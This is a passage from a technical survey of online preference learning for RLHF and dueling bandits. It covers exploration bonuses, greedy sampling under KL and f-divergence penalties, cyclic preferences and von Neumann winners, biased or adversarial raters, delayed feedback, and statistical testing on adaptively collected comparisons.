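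Their main experiment used Llama-3-8B with a reward model as the rater. In a coding test with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the program that passed more test cases won the comparison. Both experiments ran for three iterations, and the table gives the final scores in per cent.

| Method | Win rate, held-out prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Coding, easy | Coding, medium | Coding, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.5 | 36.1 | 57.6 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
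| XPO | 72.9 | 38.2 | 58.4 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| POPO | 73.2 | 40.1 | 58.2 | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| DEPO | 74.1 | 41.6 | 62.5 | 18.8 | 9.7 |

DEPO leads in every column, but its margins on held-out prompts are small, given standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.7 points. Of the 18 average rewards reported for the three baselines, 13 match those in the 2025 paper to two decimal places. New runs would be unlikely to match so closely, so the methods may not all have been run under the same conditions. The exploration weight also needs careful tuning. Doubling it reduced DEPO's win rate on held-out prompts to 72.4%, no better than DPO's.

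It is also unclear how much the uncertainty measure contributed. To avoid sampling new responses, the practical version computes the bonus only on past pairs. For these pairs, b does not depend on the policy being trained, so it does not directly reward the policy for writing something new. The default settings make b about 0.02 for a typical pair, which changes that pair's weight in the bonus gradient by at most 2%. Zhang and colleagues tried settings of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.01, but not zero. Their objective as printed also raises the probability of the sampler's responses, whereas SE-POPO's lowers it, but this may be a misprint.

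### Acting on the plain estimate

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) argues that the penalty can make a bonus unnecessary. The learner fits a reward to the comparisons, adopts the best policy for that estimate, and compares one of that policy's responses with one from the reference policy. Wu, Yang and colleagues prove that the learner's regret, measured with the penalty included, grows only with log T.

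In an ordinary bandit, a learner that acts on the plain estimate may abandon a good option after a few unlucky results. The penalty prevents this. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and write η for 1/β.

1. For any estimated reward, the factor e^(ηr) lies between 1 and e^η.
2. Z is the average of these factors under the reference policy, so it lies in the same range.
3. Dividing the two shows that π(y)/π_ref(y) lies between e^(−η) and e^η for every policy the learner might adopt, and for the best policy.
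4. Reference responses appear in every round, so the learner samples any response at least e^(−η) times as often as the best policy would write it.
5. An estimate that is accurate on the sampled comparisons is therefore also accurate on the best policy's responses, up to a constant factor.

The penalty also reduces the loss from small errors in the estimated rewards. A tiny error can switch an unpenalized policy from one response to another, but the penalty makes the policy change smoothly, and a small change near the maximum of J lowers J very little. Wu and colleagues bound the loss by η times the average squared error in reward. Squared errors shrink roughly like 1/t, and the sum of 1/t over T rounds is about log T. If the loss were proportional to the error itself, the sum would grow like √T.

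However, the constant in the bound is large. In the full proof for the Bradley-Terry model, a factor of 4ηe^(2η+1) multiplies log T and a measure of the reward class's complexity.

| η | β | Largest ratio to the reference, e^η | Constant in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 80 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 1,190 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 20 | 13,200 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 148 | 1.2 million |
| 10 | 0.1 | 22,000 | 53 billion |

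The bound exceeds the largest possible regret for at least the first 12 million rounds when β = 0.2, a moderate penalty, and there are only two candidate reward functions, a complexity of 1 and a 5% chance of failure. Wu and colleagues also cover preferences that do not come from a reward, but in that case the constant is already about 130,000 at η = 1.

The result doesn't contradict Xie and colleagues, because their example needs a number of rounds exponential in 1/β, and the constant for greedy sampling is also exponential in 1/β. Regret can therefore grow logarithmically in the long run and still be high throughout any realistic training run.

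Wu and colleagues simulated easy settings. With six options, five-dimensional inputs and η = 1, greedy sampling performed about as well as optimistic methods, with slightly higher regret in later rounds. It also converged at η = 2 and 3, so the constants are probably pessimistic, but these tests provide little evidence about much weaker penalties. It is unknown whether greedy sampling can avoid the exponential factor.

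### Penalties other than KL

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, extend the analysis to a family of penalties. An *f-divergence* is the average of f(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over reference responses, for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(x) = x ln x gives the usual KL penalty. Under certain conditions on f, the best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) h(η(r(y) − λ)),

where h is the inverse of the derivative of f, and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

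Their first algorithm adds an uncertainty bonus to the estimated reward, and its regret grows with log T. The bound has no factor like e^(2η), so optimism still has a theoretical advantage over greedy sampling when the penalty is weak. However, the learner must solve an optimisation problem each round to compute the bonus.

The second algorithm avoids this by using the slope of h. Where h is steep, a small error in reward changes the policy a lot, so the learner samples those responses more often. With the KL penalty, h is an exponential function and equals its own slope, so this rule samples from the current policy. In at least half of the rounds, the algorithm instead tilts the sampling of one response towards high estimated reward and the other towards low, in case the estimates are badly wrong. For large T, its shortfall after T rounds is on the order of 1/T.

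The bounds depend on f through the largest value of h′/h, the relative sensitivity of the policy to reward. For KL, h′/h equals 1. Adding (x − 1)² to f changes it to 1/(1 + 2x), where x is the ratio of the policy to the reference, so the largest value falls below 1. For the forward KL divergence, with f(x) = −ln x, h′/h equals x and can become large.

In simulations with ten options, the slope-based algorithm did best and greedy sampling was again competitive. The mixed penalty also led to smaller shortfalls than KL, but each shortfall is relative to the best policy under its own penalty. A penalty that keeps the policy closer to the reference makes that best policy easier to reach, so a smaller shortfall doesn't necessarily mean better responses.

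### When a bonus should help

Suppose one response has reward 1, all others have reward 0, and the reference policy writes the good one once in a million attempts. A learner that never finds it can do no better than keep the reference policy. The loss is β ln Z, which depends strongly on the penalty:

| β | Best policy's chance of writing the good response | Value lost by never finding it |
|---|---|---|
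| 1 | 0.0003% | 0.000002 |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.002 |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 0.31 |

This response is hardly worth looking for when the penalty is strong, because the best policy would hardly ever write it. Finding it is nearly all that matters when the penalty is weak, but passive sampling takes about a million attempts to do so. If the reference policy wrote it once in a hundred attempts instead, passive sampling would find it quickly at any β.

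A larger reward range has the same effect as a weaker penalty, because the solution depends on r/β. Multiplying all rewards by ten at β = 1 gives the same policies as lowering β to 0.1. A larger range also makes lopsided comparisons less informative. The guarantee for greedy sampling avoids this problem by assuming rewards between 0 and 1. An explicit bonus is therefore most likely to be worthwhile when the penalty is weak, the reward range is large and good responses are rare under the reference policy. With a reward range of 1 and β near 1, the plain estimate should be enough.

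The language-model experiments do not yet confirm this. DEPO beat DPO by 4.9 points on easy coding problems but by only 1.0 on hard ones, where correct programs are presumably rarest. The bonus steers the policy away from familiar programs, whether or not they are correct. Zhang and colleagues varied β only for DEPO, and Wu, Yang and colleagues varied η only for greedy sampling. A more direct test would be to train policies with and without a bonus at several values of β, on problems that the reference model solves at known rates.

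## Raters who are inconsistent, delayed or wrong

Reward models assume that one score per option can explain every preference. Most guarantees so far also assume that raters share a standard, answer honestly and answer before the learner picks the next pair.

### Preferences that form a cycle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.8, and raters have compared each pair 100 times. Each option has won 80 comparisons against one rival and 20 against the other, or 100 out of 200. The Bradley-Terry fit therefore gives all three the same reward and predicts 0.5 for every pair. More data only reduce the uncertainty around these wrong predictions. The standard deviation of a reward difference falls from 0.16 after 100 comparisons per pair to 0.016 after 10,000, while a win probability of 0.8 corresponds to a difference of 1.39. An ensemble doesn't help, because no set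 of scores can represent a cycle. Its members converge on equal scores, and a method that selects comparisons by their disagreement no longer selects these options.

With unbalanced data, the fit depends on which pairs the learner chose. If the learner never compared A with C, the model scores A 1.39 above B and B 1.39 above C, so it predicts that A beats C with probability 0.94, when the true probability is 0.2. A learner that relies on this prediction has no reason to compare A with C.

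Average accuracy can hide the problem. If the options appear in random order, the first one wins half of all comparisons, as the balanced fit predicts. The failure shows only in the results for each pair, where 80 wins in 100 is six standard errors from the predicted 50. Another check is to add the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)) around the loop. Under the Bradley-Terry model the sum should be zero, and here it is 4.16. Language models rarely produce the same pair twice, so to run this check an engineer has to set aside some prompts and have raters repeatedly compare three fixed answers in all three pairings.

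Raters who are each consistent can still produce a cycle when their preferences are pooled. Suppose three equal groups rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of the raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the learner can tell the groups apart, it can treat the rater's group as part of the context, and the cycle disappears. Disagreement between consistent raters cannot push all three probabilities above 2/3, however, because a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. If all three probabilities are 0.8, some raters must be making cyclic choices themselves, perhaps because they judge different pairs by different criteria.

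### The von Neumann winner

When every option loses to some other, a mixture of options can still avoid losing on average. The *von Neumann winner* is a set of probabilities w(i), adding up to 1, for which

Σ w(i) p(i,j) ≥ ½ for every option j.

In the symmetric cycle, each option gets probability 1/3. If instead A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with 0.6 and C beats A with 0.7, the von Neumann winner shows A with probability 1/7, B with 2/7 and C with 4/7. Against A, for example, this mixture wins with probability (1/7)(0.5) + (2/7)(0.1) + (4/7)(0.7) = 0.5. A has the highest Borda score, 0.60, but is shown least often because its large margin over B doesn't help it against C.

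*Contextual Dueling Bandits* shows that such a mixture always exists. Finding it means solving a game in which two players each pick an option and the one whose option wins the comparison gets a point. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a solution, and because the game is the same for both players, the solution wins at least half the time. If there is a Condorcet winner, the mixture consists of that option alone. The guarantee holds only on average, so in the uneven example, a user who is shown C would still prefer B with probability 0.6.

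In the paper, two copies of a bandit algorithm called Exp4.P learn the mixture by competing against each other. The learner has N policies, each of which picks an option for any context.

1. Both copies see the context, and each draws an option using its current probabilities over the policies.
2. A rater compares the two options.
3. The first copy receives a payoff of +1 if its option won and −1 if it lost. The second copy receives the opposite.
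4. Each copy updates its probabilities from its own payoff.

An option's payoff depends on which option the other copy chooses, so payoffs change as the copies learn. Exp4.P suits this problem because its regret guarantee holds even when payoffs change arbitrarily. With K options, N policies and T rounds, regret grows like √(KT ln(N/δ)), where δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. For five options, 1,000 policies, a million rounds and δ = 0.05, this is about 7,000, ignoring constant factors. Averaging the first copy's probabilities over all rounds gives an approximate von Neumann winner. The drawback is that time and memory grow in proportion to N.

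Wu and Liu found that Beat the Mean and RCS, like RUCB and RMED1, fail on cyclic data because they keep looking for a Condorcet winner. Sparring, an older, context-free version of the two-copy method, also had very high regret in Wu and Liu's tests. But they measured regret by the share of rivals an option beats, which can penalize a mixture that no option beats.

### A model that allows cycles

To apply general preferences to new options, the learner needs a model based on features. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, use

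p(a,b) = σ(φ(a)ᵀ Θ φ(b)),

where Θ is a *skew-symmetric* matrix, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses every sign. This ensures that p(b,a) = 1 − p(a,b).

Two features are enough to represent the symmetric cycle. A, B and C can be placed on a circle of radius 1 at angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and Θ can have 1.6 in the top right corner, −1.6 in the bottom left and zeros on the diagonal. The value inside σ is then 1.6 × sin 120° = 1.39 for A against B, B against C and C against A, which gives the required probability of 0.8. A linear reward is a special case if one of the features is a constant. With 4,096 features, Θ has up to 8.4 million free parameters, compared with 4,096 for a linear reward, so Lee and colleagues also consider low-rank matrices, which have fewer.

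Lee and colleagues aim for the mixture that no policy beats when both sides are subject to a penalty, such as the KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy. In each round, the learner fits Θ, computes the best mixture for that estimate and draws the first response from it. The second response comes from a fixed exploration policy whose responses vary in every feature direction. They suggest that several language models, or one model sampled at several temperatures, could supply this variety.

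They prove that the loss from an imperfect Θ is proportional to the squared error. The same is true of greedy sampling with a KL penalty, but their result covers a much wider class of penalties. Regret then grows with (log T)². This bound avoids a factor of e^(9η) in an earlier result for general preferences, where η is the inverse of the penalty's strength, but it depends on how well the exploration policy covers the features. A second bound, which doesn't depend on the penalty, grows with √T. With ten features and the best possible coverage, this second bound is at least 316√T before constants and logarithms, so it exceeds T for the first 100,000 rounds.

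Both bounds count only the shortfall of the first response. That is reasonable if paid raters judge the pairs and users later see only the first policy. On a live service, users would also receive the exploration policy's responses, and the regret from those could grow in proportion to T.

### Raters who depart from a common standard

In other cases there is a right answer on average, but raters depart from it. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies M raters who, in each round, all compare the same two trajectories, one from the learner's policy and one from a fixed reference policy. An ideal rater would prefer the first with probability p*, and an actual rater prefers it with probability p. For each rater, the sum of |p − p*| over all T rounds is at most ω. Regret is the shortfall in the ideal probability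 of beating the reference policy.

Their algorithm has regret of order √(T/M) + ω, ignoring factors that depend on the number of features. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than the larger of the two terms. Adding raters reduces the noise but not the effect of deviations, because in the worst case all the raters deviate in the same direction.

Suppose there are 10,000 rounds and four raters, so the first term is 50. If each rater is off by 0.01 in every round, ω is 100, twice the first term. The two terms are equal when the average deviation is only 0.005. It is almost impossible to find deviations this small by comparing raters with one another. To detect a difference of 0.01 between two raters at two standard errors, each would have to judge about 20,000 evenly matched pairs, twice as many as in the whole run. Larger differences can be detected sooner if the raters judge some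 of the same pairs, but comparing raters can't reveal a bias that all of them share.

Ignoring the deviations can be much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which an optimistic learner pools all the answers, treats them as unbiased and has regret of order ω√T. With the same numbers this is 10,000, which is also the number of rounds. The false preferences shift the estimate, but the confidence set allows only for random noise, so it can exclude the true preferences. The learner may then keep following the wrong estimate for a long time.

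Their algorithm limits the damage by giving less weight to a comparison when the plausible models' disagreement about that pair is high relative to their disagreement about earlier pairs. Biased answers to these comparisons could move the estimate furthest.

The additive bound is useful only if deviations become rare or small over time. If a rater always overrates long answers by the same amount, the total deviation grows in proportion to T, and so does any algorithm's worst-case regret. If the bias has a known cause, such as length, including that cause in the model or changing the instructions to raters may help more.

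### Deliberately false answers

Random mistakes are relatively harmless. If a rater gives the wrong answer with probability q, independently of the pair, an option that should win with probability p instead wins with probability q + (1 − 2q)p. With q = 0.1, a win probability of 0.9 falls to 0.82. The better option still wins more often, but every margin is multiplied by 1 − 2q, so the learner needs about 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many comparisons to resolve a close pair. This is 1.6 times as many for q = 0.1 and four times as many for q = 0.25.

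An adversary can do far more damage with fewer wrong answers. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) assumes a linear reward and an adversary who sees the pair and the honest answer, and can reverse up to C answers in total. Its algorithm, robust contextual dueling bandits (RCDB), has four steps.

1. Fit the reward weights to all past comparisons, multiplying each comparison's loss by its own weight w.
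2. Show the pair with the highest MaxPairUCB score (summed rewards plus uncertainty), computed from this weighted fit.
3. Record the answer, which may be false.
4. Set w = min(1, α/width), where the width is the uncertainty of the pair's reward difference before the answer arrived, and α is a constant.

With α = 0.1, a comparison in a well-studied direction with a width of 0.05 gets full weight, while one in a new direction with a width of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.2. An answer's weight times its width never exceeds α, and its influence on the estimate is at most proportional to that product, so C false answers can add only about αC to the error. The algorithm sets α in proportion to 1/C to keep this total constant. But it can't distinguish false answers from honest ones, so it also discounts honest answers about unfamiliar pairs.

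The regret bound is of order (d√T + dC)/m, where d is the number of features, T is the number of rounds, C is the number of false answers, and m is the smallest slope of the link function, which turns reward differences into probabilities. The inverse slope, 1/m, is the curvature constant κ. Di and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for general link functions. With ten features and a million rounds, d√T is 10,000, and 1,000 false answers add another 10,000, so reversing one answer in a thousand can double the bound.

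For the logistic function, a second version of the algorithm removes κ from the term with √T but not from the term with C. The learner ends up comparing good options with similar rewards, where the logistic slope is high, but the adversary can wait for a pair with very different rewards. If the better option should win 99.3% of the time, the model gives a reversed answer a probability of only 0.7%, and because the curve is flat there, few other comparisons of that kind constrain the estimate.

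Bounds for a fixed list of options look better partly because the adversary is weaker, since it has to decide which answers to change before it knows which pair the learner will show. In the comparison by Di and colleagues, the bound of a 2021 algorithm grows by K²/Δ per false answer, where K is the number of options and Δ is the smallest margin. With ten options and a margin of 0.1, that is 1,000. The bound of Versatile-DB, a 2022 algorithm, grows by only about 1 per false answer.

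RCDB needs an upper limit on C, the number of false answers, in advance. If the limit is too low, regret may grow in proportion to T. If it is too high, the learner discounts more answers than necessary, and the regret bound grows with the limit instead of the actual number of false answers. A limit of √T leaves the bound's order unchanged and allows for 1,000 false answers in a million rounds. Di and colleagues cite a 2022 result by He and colleagues showing that an algorithm that is nearly optimal with honest answers cannot also guarantee that regret grows more slowly than T when the number of false answers is well above √T.

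RCDB had lower regret than earlier dueling-bandit algorithms in simulations with several kinds of false feedback. Questions with known answers can expose a careless rater, but an adversary who recognizes them can answer them honestly and lie on the others.

### Answers that arrive late

Raters often work in batches, so the learner has to choose many pairs before it sees any answers, and it may choose the same pair repeatedly. In the example with three responses and four heads, infomax would choose A and C for every comparison in the batch, because its estimates don't change until the answers arrive. Double Thompson sampling makes new draws for each pair, so its choices vary even before any answers arrive.

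In an appendix, Wu and Liu tested the effect of delayed answers by withholding them and releasing them at fixed intervals during runs of a million rounds. The regret of ECW-RMED rose much faster with the delay than that of D-TS or D-TS+. On the nine-option cyclic matrix, ECW-RMED normally has the lowest regret of the three, but it had the highest once the delay exceeded about 300 rounds. A likely reason is that ECW-RMED uses the observed win rates to calculate how many comparisons each pair needs, so a misleading early result determines its choices for the whole batch. The test covers only win tables and these three algorithms.

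A learner with a linear reward can keep a batch varied by using the fact that a comparison's curvature depends on the pair and not on who wins:

1. Choose the pair with the most uncertain reward difference.
2. Add that pair's expected curvature to the Hessian H immediately, without waiting for the answer.
3. Recompute the uncertainties and choose the next pair.
4. When the answers arrive, refit the model and replace the provisional curvatures.

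In the earlier example, H has 6 and 2 on its diagonal, and the standard deviations are 0.82 for A against B, 0.71 for B against C and 0.41 for A against C. Without provisional updates, a batch of 20 consists entirely of A against B. With them, the learner chooses that pair eight times, after which B against C is equally uncertain, and the full batch has 14 comparisons of A with B and six of B with C. The largest remaining standard deviation is 0.42 with provisional updates and 0.46 without them. The gain is small because the two pairs share option B, and it would be larger if the batch could cover unrelated pairs.

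RUCB can do something similar by counting pending comparisons in n(i,j) while leaving the win rates unchanged. An ensemble has no such formula, but the learner can limit each batch to one pair per prompt and skip pairs whose embeddings are close to those of a pair already chosen. Training runs that use a different prompt for every comparison already get some of this variety.

If the learner can't update at all during data collection, it can choose pairs uniformly at random. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* points out that many large companies lack the infrastructure to keep changing their exploration rule, and shows how to compute an approximate von Neumann winner from uniformly random pairs. With K options, this takes about K times as many comparisons as the two-copy method, ignoring constants. For five options, 1,000 policies and a mixture that wins at least 45% of the time against any policy,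 the bounds are about 25,000 comparisons with uniformly random pairs and 5,000 with the two-copy method.

### Testing hypotheses on the collected data

After a run, researchers may want to use the comparisons to test whether one option is better than another. Standard tests assume that the results did not influence how many comparisons each pair received, which is false for every adaptive method.

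For example, suppose a challenger is as good as the leader. The learner compares them twice, stops if the challenger loses both times, and otherwise compares them twice more. A quarter of the time, the challenger finishes with zero wins in two comparisons. Otherwise it averages 2.33 wins in four. Its observed win rate therefore averages 0.44, although its true win rate is 0.50. This bias arises because the learner stops after an unlucky start, before later results can offset it.

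Saxena, Chen and Liu (2021), in *Statistical Consequences of Dueling Bandits*, measured the consequences for experiments in education, where students might choose between two versions of course material. They compared double Thompson sampling with uniformly random pairs for three and five options. Neither method compared an option with itself. The options were either equally good or differed by a small, medium or large amount, equivalent to win probabilities of 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75. The researchers ran 5,000 simulations of each condition and, after each simulation, ran a chi-squared test on every pair at the 5% level.

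Double Thompson sampling produced more false positives than random sampling when all options were equally good, and had less *statistical power* (the probability of detecting a real difference) when they differed. Random sampling reached 80% power with fewer participants in both the three-option and five-option experiments. Double Thompson sampling rarely compares losing options with each other, so it provides little evidence about which is better. But it had lower regret and showed the best option to almost every participant. The results on Microsoft's ranking data were similar, although in a few runs most participants did not get the best option, possibly because the differences between options were tiny.

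Saxena and colleagues recommend random sampling when participants are few and detecting differences matters most, and double Thompson sampling when participants' experience matters more. They suggest future methods could move between the two.

Some analyses remain valid on adaptive data. If the model is correct, the posterior is the same whether or not the learner chose pairs adaptively, because the selection rule depends only on results that the posterior already includes. Confidence bounds that hold in every round, such as RUCB's with a large enough α, also remain valid, but they are much wider than an ordinary interval. A third option is to record each pair's probability of selection and weight each answer by the inverse of that probability. An answer about a pair that had a 1% chance of selection then counts a hundred times, which makes the estimate noisy. This method fails for a rule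 like infomax, which gives most pairs no chance of selection.

The simplest safeguard is to reserve some comparisons for random pairs and run the tests only on those. A test needs about 87 random comparisons of a pair to detect a win probability of 0.65 with 80% power at the 5% level. It needs about 785 to detect a win probability of 0.55, or 2,355 for all three pairs among three options and 7,850 for all ten pairs among five. Researchers who test every pair also have to correct for the number of tests, since ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false positive on random data.
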